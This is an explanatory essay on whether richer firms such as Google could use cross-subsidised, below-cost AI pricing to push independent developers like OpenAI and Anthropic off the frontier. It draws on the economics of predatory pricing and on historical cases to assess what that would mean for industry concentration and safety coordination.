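# Deep-pocket cross-subsidy and the future concentration of frontier AI

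## What is cross-subsidised pricing, and why might it matter for frontier AI?

A company cross-subsidises a product when it covers that product's losses with profits from another. A supermarket does this when it sells milk at a loss and makes up the money on other groceries. The practice is old and usually unremarkable. It matters for frontier AI because the few companies that build the most capable models fund them in very different ways. Google can draw on advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable second business and have relied heavily on investors. If the richer companies sold AI below cost for longer than the others could withstand, the number of companies at the frontier might fall. That might change how well the industry and governments handle AI's dangers, for better or worse.

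Sherwood News' *Welcome to the OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google price wars* argues that Google's advertising income lets it treat AI as a loss leader, whereas for companies that depend on AI sales "a price war could be a bloodbath". The article also says AI already sells at a steep loss, though whether that is right depends on which costs one counts.

### What a frontier developer sells, and what it pays for

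A frontier developer is a company whose best model is the most capable one open to the public, or within about six months of it. It sells access to its models mainly in two ways. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee to use a chatbot or coding tool up to some limit. Businesses that build AI into their own products mostly pay by the token, a small piece of text, often only part of a word. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor research profile, usage-based charges brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other 21 percent. Prices are set per million tokens and are lower for text the model reads than for text it writes ($2 and $10 for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5).

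A developer's costs come from serving, training and research. Serving users, which the industry calls inference, takes chips and electricity every time a model answers, so its cost grows with use. Training produces the model, and the developer pays for it once, however many tokens the model goes on to process. Research covers the experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models that come before a final training run.

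Research accounts for more spending than the usual talk of "training costs" implies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took about $500 million, or 10 percent, of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated 23 and 12 percent respectively. A developer in financial trouble could therefore save a great deal by cutting back its experiments while still selling its existing model, though it would soon fall behind.

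Whether OpenAI's revenue covered its costs in 2025 depends on which costs are counted. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported revenue of $13.1 billion, against $7.5 billion for "cost of revenue" (very roughly, serving customers) and $19.2 billion for research and development. Revenue comfortably exceeded the cost of revenue but was only about half of the two costs combined.

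### Other profits or other people's money

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft earn large profits from advertising, shopping, software and cloud computing, and their managers can put part of those profits into AI without persuading an outside investor. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent developers, meaning frontier developers with no large profitable business besides AI. Independent developers are not necessarily short of cash. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion over the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*). But neither company has another large source of profit to fall back on if the price of AI drops.

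The contrast between rich companies and independent labs is not clear-cut. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that capital spending on AI now takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading data centre construction. Google has announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Rich companies also have stakes in the independents' survival. Google is an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing power, so Google would lose a customer and an investment if a price war ruined Anthropic.

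SpaceX, which now owns the former xAI, is a mixed case. It has a rocket and satellite business, but it also raised $75 billion from public investors in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It also rents some of its data-centre capacity to competitors, including Anthropic and Google.

### Below which cost?

Below-cost pricing means selling below a stated measure of cost, whatever the motive. To see why the measure needs stating, suppose a developer spends $4 billion on training a model and expects to sell a quadrillion tokens before replacing it. Training then costs $4 per million tokens and serving costs another $3, for a total of $7, excluding research.

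| Price per million tokens | Left after serving ($3) | Left after serving and training ($7) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $7 | $3 |
| $5 | $2 | –$2 |
| $2 | –$1 | –$5 |

At $10 per million tokens, the price covers serving and training and leaves $3 for research, overheads and profit. At $5, it covers serving and half of the training. Once the model exists, the developer does better to sell at $5 than to turn the customer away, since every million tokens sold brings in $2 more than it costs to serve. But a developer that never charges more will not earn back what the model cost. At $2, it loses $1 on every million tokens before counting training, so more customers make the loss bigger.

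The same arithmetic applies to subscriptions, though it is less visible. Someone on a $20 monthly plan pays $10 per million tokens if they use two million, $5 if they use four million, and $2 if they use ten million. A company can therefore make money on light users and lose money on heavy users of the same plan, which is a small cross-subsidy within an AI business.

Competition authorities have standard names for these thresholds. International Competition Network's *Unilateral Conduct Workbook Chapter 4* (2012), a manual for the world's competition agencies, lists five:

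- Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit.
- Average variable cost takes all the costs that rise and fall with output and divides them by output.
- Average avoidable cost is what the company would have saved, per unit, by not making the extra output in question.
- Long-run average incremental cost is everything the product adds to the company's costs over its life, including development such as model training.
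- Average total cost also includes a share of whatever the company spends in common on all its products.

In the example, the first three measures each come to about $3, and long-run incremental cost comes to $7. Average total cost is higher because it also includes general research and the head office. In an International Competition Network survey, member agencies cited average variable cost most often, and a growing number were turning to avoidable cost. Almost none used marginal cost, partly because it is hard to calculate.

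Real developers' costs are much less certain than the figures of $3 and $4 suggest. The training figure depends on a sales forecast. If the developer sells two quadrillion tokens instead of one, training falls to $2 per million tokens and a price of $5 covers all its costs. Rivals may be unable to tell a company that charges $5 because it hopes for such growth from one that is trying to drive them out of business.

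Serving cost is also hard to determine. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity in Anthropic's prospectus, about 70 percent of which cannot be cancelled. If a developer must pay for its chips either way and cannot put them to other work or rent them out, it saves little by serving fewer tokens, so its avoidable cost could be well under $3.

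It also matters whose costs one uses. Google designs its own chips, which may make its serving cheaper. Suppose a richer company could serve the million tokens for $1.50. At a price of $2, it would earn 50 cents over its serving cost, while a rival with a cost of $3 would lose a dollar. The International Competition Network explains that agencies generally use the price-cutter's own costs, because a company seldom knows what its rivals spend and because the agencies do not want to shelter inefficient firms. By that measure, the richer company is just the cheaper producer, at least for serving.

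### When a low price is predatory

Predatory pricing is a price cut that is profitable only because it removes, weakens or disciplines a rival. OECD's *Predatory Pricing* describes it more briefly as "pricing so low that competitors quit rather than compete", after which the predator can raise its prices. That description leaves out discipline, where the rival stays in business but learns to stop undercutting the predator. An AI price war could also end this way, with higher token prices and as many developers as before.

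The predator aims to earn back the losses from its price cut through higher profits after rivals have gone or given way, which is called recoupment. In the token example, each million tokens sold at $2 loses $5 against the cost of serving and training, and each million sold later at $10 earns $3 above it. To break even, before interest, the predator must sell five million tokens at $10 for every three million it sold at $2. It cannot do that if customers have an alternative at $7, for example from a new entrant, a revived rival or an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If recoupment fails, customers will have had cheap tokens at the predator's expense.

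Companies don't always price below cost to drive out rivals. They also do it to make a new product known or to win follow-on sales. Google might run its Gemini models at a loss for years to keep people using its search engine. That would be a cross-subsidy, but it would count as predation only if the plan depended on a rival retreating. OpenAI can sell below cost without a cross-subsidy, since its investors can cover the difference. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* lists low-cost subscriptions among the most heavily subsidised AI products and compares them with the Uber rides that venture capital once helped to pay for.

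How long the low prices last may matter more to a rival than the reason for them. A company with a deep pocket, or long purse, can bear losses for longer than its rival can. Investors ought to be willing to back an equally good competitor, so economists have needed formal models to explain why a deeper pocket should be enough to beat one. Courts have their own tests for when such pricing breaks the law.

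### Counting developers

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold a market's sales or capability. The simplest measure is the number of firms. The usual refinement, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), is to square each firm's percentage share and add the results. Five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent score 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities generally treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated, which would include one split equally among five AI developers.

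A market with more firms can still score as more concentrated on the index. If one firm has 60 percent of the market and four others have 10 percent each, the index is 4,000, higher than for the three firms above. Someone worried about prices would probably look at the index, while someone who wants every developer to sign a safety agreement may care more about the number of firms.

Measuring concentration in AI also requires choosing what to take shares of. A company with a model near the frontier may sell very little because it gives the model away or uses it mainly in its own products, so shares of sales, the obvious measure, can understate its capability. Open-weight models widen this gap between sales and capability. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model with open weights in July 2026, and American hosting companies now sell access to it, so some of the revenue from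 Moonshot's work is counted as other companies' sales.

Concentration looks different again when measured by computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 28 percent of the five's total, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta's AI laboratory 16 and SpaceX's AI laboratory 10. These shares give a concentration index of roughly 2,200, close to the 2,000 of an even split. The estimates have wide margins, and they measure use rather than ownership. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI computing power at that date, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they ran on. A price war could shift sales towards Google within months without changing the number of companies able to train a frontier model. That number could also fall with little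 change in sales shares, if a developer with few customers gave up.

### The chain of claims

The worry about deep pockets strings together several claims:

1. Richer companies use profits from elsewhere to sell AI below cost.
2. Independent developers must match those prices or lose customers, and investors stop funding them.
3. Without funding they leave the frontier: they close, sell themselves to a larger company or stop building the most capable models.
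4. Nobody takes their place, so fewer frontier developers remain.
5. The smaller number changes safety, by making it easier or harder for governments to oversee developers and for developers to coordinate.

Safety coordination here means developers agreeing on, or jointly keeping to, limits, tests or pauses that would be costly for any one of them to adopt alone.

Any step in this argument can fail even if the others hold. Low prices may come from cheaper chips and better engineering rather than subsidy. Investors may respond to a price war by putting in more money if they expect the survivors to do well. A developer that runs short of money may shrink or borrow and still keep a model close to the frontier. If one does leave the market, a newcomer can hire its staff and rent the data centres it used. People who expect the industry to shrink to fewer companies also disagree about whether that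 would be good for safety. An agreement would involve fewer parties, but each company would be richer and harder for a government to stand up to.

The last claim does not depend on the first, either. If training becomes too expensive for all but two or three companies, fewer companies will remain at the frontier even without a price war, and the effect on safety will matter just as much.

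## How could a richer firm drive out an equally good rival?

In the long-purse story, two firms make the same product at the same cost, but one has $20 billion in the bank and the other has $3 billion. The richer firm cuts its price until each is losing $1 billion a quarter. After nine months the poorer firm runs out of money and closes, leaving the market to the richer firm, which has also lost $3 billion.

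But in this story both firms can work out in advance how a price war would end, so it never happens. If the poorer firm knows it would be bankrupt in nine months, it does better to leave or sell itself now and keep its $3 billion. If it has $12 billion instead, and having the market to itself is worth only $10 billion to the richer firm, the richer firm has no reason to start a price war.

The economist Lester Telser argued along these lines in 1966. *Excess Liquidity against Predation* (Zusai 2009) recounts his view that a firm's cash reserves and credit lines determine how long it can hold out, so a large enough reserve makes an attack too expensive for a rational rival. A later version of the same work (Zusai 2012) adds that Telser expected the richer firm to buy the smaller one, using the threat of a price war to lower the purchase price. But Telser took the size of the reserve as given,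 whereas a firm with $3 billion that is as good as its rival should be able to borrow the other $9 billion.

### McGee's objections

John McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, examined the trial record of Standard Oil, which supposedly won its oil monopoly through predatory pricing, and found little sign of it. His other objection, the one that matters here, was that the usual account was "logically deficient", a phrase that Henderson still quotes in *Why Predatory Pricing Is Highly Unlikely*.

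McGee's most basic point was that the larger seller loses more from a price cut. Suppose the predator sells 80 million units a year and its victim sells 20 million. If both sell at $1 a unit below cost, the predator loses $80 million a year and the victim $20 million. The gap then widens, because the low price attracts new buyers whom the predator must serve to keep the price down, while the victim can cut its output or shut for a while. Profits in other markets don't reduce the predator's losses. McGee pointed out that even if Standard Oil had a complete monopoly elsewhere, it would still lose money wherever it sold below cost.

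He thought a firm in that position would do better to buy its competitors, because a price war wastes money that the two sides could have shared. A competitive firm costs little more than the value of its assets, and the buyer could pay even a stubborn owner anything up to the value of the future monopoly profits without losing on the deal.

McGee also denied that an efficient victim would fail for lack of cash. He argued that lenders can see the predator cannot lose money forever, so they should be willing to fund a firm that will be profitable once prices recover.

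Finally, he doubted that bankrupting a rival would be worth much. A bankrupt company's factory is still standing, and when the predator raises its price, the old owner or a new one can reopen it. Murray Rothbard went further in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, arguing that a new owner who bought the plant cheaply out of bankruptcy would have lower costs than the failed firm and so would be a more dangerous competitor.

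These arguments were also influential outside economics. *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation* (Giocoli, 2022) reports that when the lawyers Robert Bork and Ward Bowman attacked American antitrust policy in *Fortune* magazine, they relied on only two authorities, McGee and his Chicago colleague Aaron Director. *Predatory Pricing: Strategic Theory and Legal Policy* (Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, 2000) disagrees with McGee but concedes that for a long time nobody had a coherent opposing theory. It also accepts that the simple long-purse story fails as a general account, because it leaves out investors who might fund the victim's fight.

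### Why investors might abandon a good firm

Most later work builds on the answer in Bolton and Scharfstein's *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990). It starts from the fact that investors have good reasons, unconnected with predation, to stop funding firms that report poor results, which a rival can exploit.

In a made-up example, a young company needs $5 billion a year from an investor. It brings in $4 billion in a bad year and $34 billion in a good one. Six years in ten are bad, so it averages $16 billion a year and is well worth funding. But only the managers know which kind of year they have had, and they can hide profits in the accounts or spend the money on things that suit them. If the company were going to last only one year, they would always report a bad one, hand over $4 billion and keep the rest. The investor would be certain to lose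 $1 billion, and so would never invest.

Over two years, the investor can threaten to fund the second year only if the managers report a good first year and pay accordingly. The managers expect to keep $12 billion in the second year, which is the average of $16 billion less the $4 billion they will admit to. After a good first year, they are therefore willing to pay up to $12 billion on top of the $4 billion to stay in business, and the investor asks for all of it. The investor loses $1 billion if the first year is bad and makes $10 billion over the two years if the first is good, for an average profit of $3.4 billion.

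The threat is believable because the second year, taken alone, would lose the investor $1 billion. It is also wasteful, because six times in ten the investor closes a company that would have been worth running for another year.

Now suppose the company has a competitor with plenty of its own cash. The competitor knows that one bad year will end the company's funding, and it can make a bad year more likely by cutting its price. The price cut pays if

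A richer firm can profit from cutting its price to drive out an equally good rival if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the price cut. The expected gain is the product of three things: how much the price cut raises the rival's chance of bad results, how much less likely the rival is to be funded again after bad results than after good ones, and how much the richer firm gains if the rival leaves.

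In symbols, this is (b₂ – b₁)(q – p)(M – D) > c. Here b₂ is the chance of refunding after a good year, and b₁ is the chance after a bad one. The price cut raises the chance of a bad year from p to q. M is the competitor's later profit if it has the market to itself, D is its later profit if it has to share, and c is the cost of the cut. *Predation Due to Bargaining Power Difference in Financial Contracting* (Chan, Fung and Lu, 2013) restates and extends the model, with the same three terms on the benefit side.

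In the example, the investor always renews funding after a good year and never after a bad one, so the first term is 1. If the price cut raises the chance of a bad year from 60 to 90 percent, and being alone in the market is worth an extra $10 billion, the expected gain is 1 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $3 billion. A price cut costing $2 billion is therefore a good investment, even though it changes the outcome in only three cases out of ten.

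An earlier draft of the work, *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation* (1988), stresses that everyone in this model knows the company is worth funding on average. The price cut fools no one about this, but it damages the arrangement that keeps the managers honest, so the company can lose a price war to a rival that is no better at making the product.

### What it costs to protect the victim

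The investor can make the company a less tempting target by being more willing to fund it again after a bad year. If it promises to do so half the time, the first term in the condition falls from 1 to 0.5, and the price cut is worth only $1.5 billion to a competitor. A competitor that would have to spend $2 billion on the cut would then lose money by making it.

But the managers also have less reason to admit a good year. They already have an even chance of more funding if they report a bad one, so they will pay only $6 billion extra, not $12 billion, to make the funding certain. The investor's average profit drops to $0.7 billion.

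The investor could get the same protection with a stricter contract. If it never funds the firm again after a bad year and does so only half the time after a good one, the gap between the two probabilities is again 0.5. Economists call this a "shallow pocket" contract and the more forgiving version a "deep pocket" contract.

| Refunded after a good year / a bad year | Value of the price cut to the competitor | Would it spend $2bn? | Investor's average profit | Company's chance of a second year |
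|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always / never | $3bn | Yes | $0.1bn | 10% |
| Always / half the time | $1.5bn | No | $0.7bn | 70% |
| Half the time / never | $1.5bn | No | $1.2bn | 20% |

With no predator in the market, the contract in the top row would earn the investor $3.4 billion and give the company a 40 percent chance of a second year. The shallow pocket is the investor's best response to the threat of predation, and Chan and colleagues find the same preference in their version of the model. But it protects the company poorly, because the company's chance of survival halves even without a price war. Someone looking only for below-cost prices would miss this harm.

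Both defences depend on the competitor knowing the terms and believing that the investor will stick to them. Christopher Snyder extended the model in 1996 by letting the investor and the company renegotiate after the price cut but before the results came in. Chan and colleagues report that this made predation more likely, because the competitor is less deterred by terms that the two sides can rewrite.

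The theory also requires a business that can have bad years even when no rival attacks it. Zusai notes that if a company were sure to do well when left alone and sure to do badly under attack, the investor's best contract would keep funding it through the attack, and the predation would not occur. The argument is therefore strongest for risky businesses, where a poor year might have several causes.

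Lenders seldom protect a firm with a contract that excuses losses caused by a price war. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan explain that managers would blame a predator for every disappointing year, and the lender, as an outsider, often could not tell whether they were right. Even a lender that could tell would have to prove it in court for the clause to work. The lender might instead take over the company, but it probably would not know how to run it. Much the same applies to other investors. Venture capitalists pay in stages and stop when early results disappoint, and shareholders can decline to buy new shares.

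A richer firm can usually escape this problem because it is spending its own money. But a firm does not have to be rich to drive out a rival. In the model by Chan and colleagues, both firms depend on outside investors, but one can dictate terms to its investors while the other has to accept what it is offered. That difference alone can make predation profitable, although the stronger firm must account for the risk that it will lose its own funding after a bad year. When the two firms bargain on equal terms, neither tries to drive the other out.

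### Reserves and debt

Telser's large reserve would solve the problem if a young firm could get one. Zusai considers a firm that borrows money to keep in the bank as a deterrent. The firm can later claim that a price war has used up the reserve and ask the lender to forgive the loan. If the lender cannot check, it will lend only against assets it can seize, so a firm with few assets cannot borrow enough to make itself safe. Here too the harm comes without a price war, because in Zusai's model such a firm protects itself by building less capacity than it otherwise would, so that the richer firm has less to gain from removing it.

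Borrowing can also make a firm vulnerable to a price war. Poitevin (1989), in *Financial Signalling and the "Deep-Pocket" Argument*, assumed that investors know what an established firm is worth but cannot tell a good newcomer from a bad one. A good newcomer can prove itself by taking on a lot of debt, because a bad one could not bear the same risk of bankruptcy. The established firm has nothing to prove, so it raises money by selling shares, which never have to be repaid. It can then use a price war to make the newcomer miss a debt payment and go bankrupt.

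A third way to drive out an equally good rival is to deplete its owners' stake. In a 1985 model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, which Chan and colleagues summarise, a bank cannot cheaply check a borrower's profits, so it requires the owners to put in a minimum amount of their own money. If a price war reduces that money below the minimum, the firm can no longer meet the bank's terms, even though it may still be a good business.

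### Money from head office

When the richer firm has several businesses, head office decides each year how much of the firm's cash the contested business gets. Economists call this movement of money between businesses in the same company or group an internal capital market.

Head office is in some ways a better backer than an outside investor. It can inspect the books, replace the managers and judge for itself whether a price war explains the losses, without having to prove anything to a court. It has less need to threaten to close a business after one bad year, so a rival has less to gain by causing a bad year. Giacinta Cestone and Chiara Fumagalli made a related argument in 2005, that a business group with plenty of cash can send it to whichever unit is under pressure, making that unit a stronger competitor.

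A group that can move money into a contested market can also move it out. John Matsusaka and Vikram Nanda (2002) saw this flexibility as a possible weakness against a more focused firm. Suppose a group expects a given sum to earn $1 billion in the contested market during the price war, and $1.2 billion in another of its businesses. Head office should move the money to the other business, while an independent firm with no other business would stay for the same $1 billion. If the independent and its investors expect the group to withdraw, they have a reason to keep competing.

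Economists have disagreed about whether diversification makes a firm more vulnerable to predation. *Financial Predation by the 'Weak'* (Bougheas and Thananittayaudom, 2005) describes a 1988 model by Hilke and Nelson in which large diversified firms are more likely than small ones to give way under attack, because they have already paid to enter other markets and can switch to them cheaply. Levy argued the opposite in 1989, reasoning that a firm able to shift assets into a threatened business has, in effect, spare capacity, which should deter attackers. Both effects can be real. Which is stronger presumably depends on how much the contested market matters to the group, and the group's total wealth is a poor measure of that.

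The predator can also be the smaller firm in the market under attack. Bougheas and Thananittayaudom model a market leader that relies on borrowed money and a smaller follower that has its own money. The follower can produce so much that the leader's revenue falls below its loan repayment, then take over when the lender pulls out. The leader can prevent this by producing less from the start, sometimes so much less that the follower outsells it.

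Managers may also not want to fight. The economist John Lott argued that managers of large public companies, if paid on short-term profits, have little reason to accept years of losses. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan reply that such managers usually also hold shares or options, which give them an interest in the later gains. The firm that starts a price war may not be the rich one, either. Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback and Contagion through Distressed Competition*, observe that firms tend to compete more aggressively when they are in financial trouble, which cuts their own margins as well as their rivals'.

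### Reputation and spoiled experiments

A price war that loses money in one market may pay for itself by frightening competitors away from others. The old objection to this idea is the chain-store paradox. In the last market where a chain faces a challenger, it has no reputation left to protect, so it will not fight there. The challenger in the second-to-last market can work this out and expects no fight either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, so no challenger is afraid of the chain. The argument fails if there is no known last market, or if challengers are unsure of the chain's motives. A challenger that thinks the chain might have low costs, or like a fight, has to take its past behaviour seriously. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan add that reputation makes an attack on a rival's funding more effective. Once one newcomer has failed, lenders are more wary of the next. They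 also expect fewer buyers for a failed firm's assets, so they stand to recover less in a bankruptcy and set harsher terms in advance.

In a signal-jamming model of predation, the established firm stops a newcomer from finding out whether its product would sell. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan give an example in which a newcomer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that demand is high, which would be worth $50,000, and a 70 percent chance that it is low, which would be worth $10,000. The average is $22,000, so the newcomer will not build a $30,000 factory without knowing more. But it can run a trial in one town for $5,000 and build only if demand turns out to be high. That gives it a 30 percent chance of making $20,000, or $6,000 on average, which is slightly more than the trial costs. If the established firm slashes its price in that town, the newcomer learns only how its product sells during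 a price war, so it stays out. It may know exactly what the established firm is doing and still be unable to work out what it would have sold at normal prices.

A firm can also use low prices to bluff about its costs. If it cuts its price from $60 to $40, it may have found a cheaper way of making the product, or it may only want its rival to think so. The rival might suspect a bluff and still leave if it has a safe alternative and would lose everything by staying if the cheaper method were real.

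### Getting the money back

Bolton, Brodley and Riordan offer several answers to McGee's point about the abandoned factory. The rival may survive but stop undercutting the predator, in which case no factory comes up for sale. If the rival does close, its factory may be too small to compete without further investment, and the new owner's backers will fear a price war just as the last owner's did. Assets that can be used elsewhere, such as aircraft, will not sell cheaply, because buyers in other markets want them too. Customers whose supplier has just collapsed may hesitate to trust its successor. The predator may also be willing to pay the most for the assets, because buying them would give it a monopoly, while any other buyer would get only a business that faces competition.

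Customers could in principle prevent this by signing long contracts with the victim, since they will pay more if it disappears. But each would rather let others take the risk. The predator can also win a few large customers by offering them better terms than the victim does, and it needs only enough of them to keep the victim too small to be viable.

How quickly newcomers arrive still matters a great deal. *A Dynamic Model of Predation* (Rey, Spiegel and Stahl, 2025) studies an established firm that may face one challenger after another indefinitely. No firm in the model is short of money or information. The outcome depends on how much profit the established firm gives up in a year of fighting, compared with the extra profit it makes in a year without a rival.

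Suppose the firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. If its reputation for fighting keeps all newcomers out, their formula implies that it can afford to give up as much as $9 for each extra $1 of profit a year. If newcomers are undeterred and one turns up in one year out of ten on average, the limit is about $4.30. If one turns up every other year, it falls to 82 cents. McGee was right that a steady supply of new competitors can make predation a waste of money, but wrong to take that supply for granted, because whether newcomers come depends partly on what they expect to happen to them.

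Rey and colleagues also find that the same market can turn out either way, depending on what the challenger expects. A challenger that expects to be fought every year leaves at the first price cut, but if it expects the established firm to give up next year, it may sit out this year's losses, and then fighting doesn't drive it out.

### The conditions

Bolton, Brodley and Riordan say a plaintiff should have to show the first five things below before a court takes a claim of financial predation seriously. The last two follow from the rest of the theory.

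1. The rival depends on outside money.
2. Its investors decide whether to continue on the strength of its early results, such as cash flow, revenue or market share.
3. The price cut worsens those results enough to put further funding in doubt.
4. The richer firm knows, or can easily find out, that the rival is exposed in this way.
5. The richer firm can pay for the price cut itself, or can raise money on much better terms than the rival.
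6. The expected gain is larger than the cost of the cut, after allowing for the chance that the rival survives and for how soon a newcomer or a new owner of the rival's assets would bring prices down again.
7. If the richer firm has other businesses, its head office would rather keep paying for the fight than put the money into one of them.

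## How often have rich firms won price wars this way?

Nobody has a reliable count. The two best-known attempts both relied on American court cases but reached different results. In his 1969 dissertation, *The Myth of Predatory Pricing*, Roland Koller found 23 cases with records good enough to judge. He concluded that the price-cutter had attempted predation in seven and succeeded in four. Richard Zerbe and Donald Cooper later re-examined the cases from 1940 onwards, extended the series to 1982, and found predatory pricing in 27 out of 40.

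Bolton, Brodley and Riordan report both counts and think each is probably too low. A victim leaves no trial record if it settles, gives in and raises its prices, or sells itself to the predator, since such a sale usually includes a promise not to sue. The law also affected what Koller could find, because from 1936 American law was so hostile to large firms undercutting small local ones that lawyers warned their clients against it. Only six of Koller's 23 cases are from before 1936, but they include two of his four successes.

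Court cases can also mislead in the other direction. People sue over price cuts that look suspicious, so even Koller's seven in 23 would overstate how often an ordinary price cut is predatory. A company losing customers to a cheaper competitor also has an incentive to call that competitor a predator, especially in America, where a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses. Studies of single industries are more informative, because researchers can sometimes find the costs, the private letters and the prices at which rivals sold out.

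### Ships, sugar, tobacco and oil

Between 1879 and 1929, British shipping lines ran cartels, known as conferences, on the routes to India, South Africa and the Far East. Price-fixing and predation were both legal, so the members wrote about them freely. After a line called Strick tried to join the trade, members discussed in letters "punishing Strick by making him take unremunerative rates". Bolton, Brodley and Riordan mention another conference that sent empty ships to the Chinese port of Hankow to underbid a newcomer there.

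*Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) covers 47 cases in which a new line entered one of these three trades. The cartel started a price war in 14 of them, typically halving its rates for about three months. Six of those 14 newcomers left, and the cartel admitted the other eight. It also admitted many of the remaining 33 without a price war.

Scott Morton then tested which newcomers the cartels chose to attack. Lines less than five years old, which had seldom built up cash reserves, were about 36 percent more likely to face a price war than older ones. Large lines were less likely to face one, as were those that entered during trade booms, when a price war would have cost the cartel more. The time since the last war made no difference, which counts against the idea that the cartels fought to keep up a reputation.

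This is good evidence that cartels attacked weak newcomers, but weaker evidence that those newcomers were vulnerable because they lacked money. Scott Morton did not know how much money they had, and young shipping lines also lack experience and regular customers. *Social Status, Entry and Predation* (Podolny and Scott Morton, 1999) found that newcomers whose owners had high social status were 40 percent less likely to be attacked. Such owners may have had richer families, but the cartel may also have trusted them more to keep to its prices. Scott Morton also had no cost figures, so her study cannot show that the cartels sold below cost. At least one newcomer, a shipowner called Houston, could cover his costs at half the usual rates.

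Costs are easier to establish in sugar refining, because most of the cost of an extra pound of refined sugar is the raw sugar, which had a published price. In *Predation and its rate of return*, Genesove and Mullin (2006) used those prices to study the American Sugar Refining Company, or Sugar Trust, between 1887 and 1914. They compared its prices with its marginal costs during two price wars that followed the arrival of large competitors. They also estimated the lowest margins that ordinary competition would have produced, and found that actual margins were lower still. Both price wars were predatory by these tests.

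Price wars most clearly benefited the Trust by letting it buy newcomers and small refiners more cheaply. They may also have discouraged other firms from building refineries. The Trust fought only when doing so cost it little relative to its rivals, which partly answers McGee's point that the larger seller loses more. But it did not always win. Arbuckle Brothers, which entered in 1898 and could draw on a large coffee business, was still refining sugar after the price war ended.

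Malcolm Burns's *Predatory Pricing and the Acquisition Cost of Competitors* (1986) found a similar effect on purchase prices in tobacco, based on 43 companies that the American Tobacco Company bought between 1891 and 1906. Companies that American Tobacco had attacked sold for less than they otherwise would have, and so did those that sold out peacefully, apparently because they had seen what happened to the others. American Tobacco sometimes used firms it secretly owned, which posed as independents and undercut a rival in its home territory. In both tobacco and sugar, the predator fought rivals as well as buying them, and the fighting lowered the purchase price, whereas McGee saw buying rivals as the alternative to fighting them.

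McGee found little sign of predatory pricing by Standard Oil, but the evidence is still in dispute, so the case should not carry much weight on either side. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard hurt its rivals mainly by raising their costs, not by cutting its own prices. It did this through its hold over the railways, which charged its competitors more to ship their oil. James Dalton and Louis Esposito went back to the trial record in 2007 and found a good deal of evidence of predatory pricing that they thought McGee had missed.

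Scott Morton describes two other studies that are closer to cross-subsidy. David Weiman and Richard Levin found that Southern Bell, a regional telephone company, priced below cost where it had competitors and earned far less per telephone there than elsewhere. By 1913 it had driven out or merged with most of those competitors. Josh Lerner found that financially healthy makers of computer disk drives charged less for drives that competed closely with those of a firm short of money. The disk-drive study matters because the industry was modern, fast-moving and dependent on outside investors.

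### Does a rich parent keep competitors away?

A weakness of case studies is that people choose dramatic cases. In *The deep-pocket effect of internal capital markets*, Boutin, Cestone and colleagues (2013) tested more generally whether fewer newcomers enter an industry when the firms already in it belong to groups with a lot of cash in their other businesses. They studied French manufacturing from 1995 to 2004, using tax and ownership records for about 70,000 firms a year.

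Their main regression, leaving out the control variables, is:

entry = –0.007 × log(cash in the rest of the group) – 0.005 × log(firms' own cash) + …

Entry is the share of an industry's sales made by firms that are new that year, and both cash figures come from the year before. The controls include the industry's size, growth, profitability and concentration, and the efficiency of its existing firms. The regression also accounts for permanent differences between industries and for shocks that affect all industries in a given year. In effect, it compares the same industry across years when the parent groups were richer or poorer.

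The effect is real but small. When group cash rises by 10 percent, entry falls by 0.07 percentage points. Since newcomers make 16 percent of sales in an average industry and year, this is a relative drop of about 0.4 percent. Doubling group cash would lower entry by only half a percentage point. The firms' own cash has no clear effect once the regression includes the group's.

The average hides large differences between industries. An earlier draft, *The Deep-Pocket Effect of Internal Capital Markets* (Boutin, Cestone and colleagues, 2011), reports the regression separately for different groups of industries. The table converts its coefficients into the implied change in entry when group cash doubles.

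| Industries or years compared | Where the effect should be strong | Where it should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow growth in patents | –0.8 points | –0.1 points |
| Fewest or most tangible assets (bottom and top quarters) | –1.1 points | about zero |
| Downturn or boom | –0.9 points | about zero |
| High or low need for outside finance | –0.6 points | –0.3 points |

The first two differences are statistically solid, the third is borderline and the last could be due to chance. Group cash had no effect on entry into textiles, where there was little patenting, but it mattered in medical imaging, where patents more than doubled. The published version also finds no effect in industries rich in tangible assets. A steelmaker can pledge its plant to a bank, so a competitor's rich parent matters less to it than to a publisher or a maker of medical scanners, which has less to pledge.

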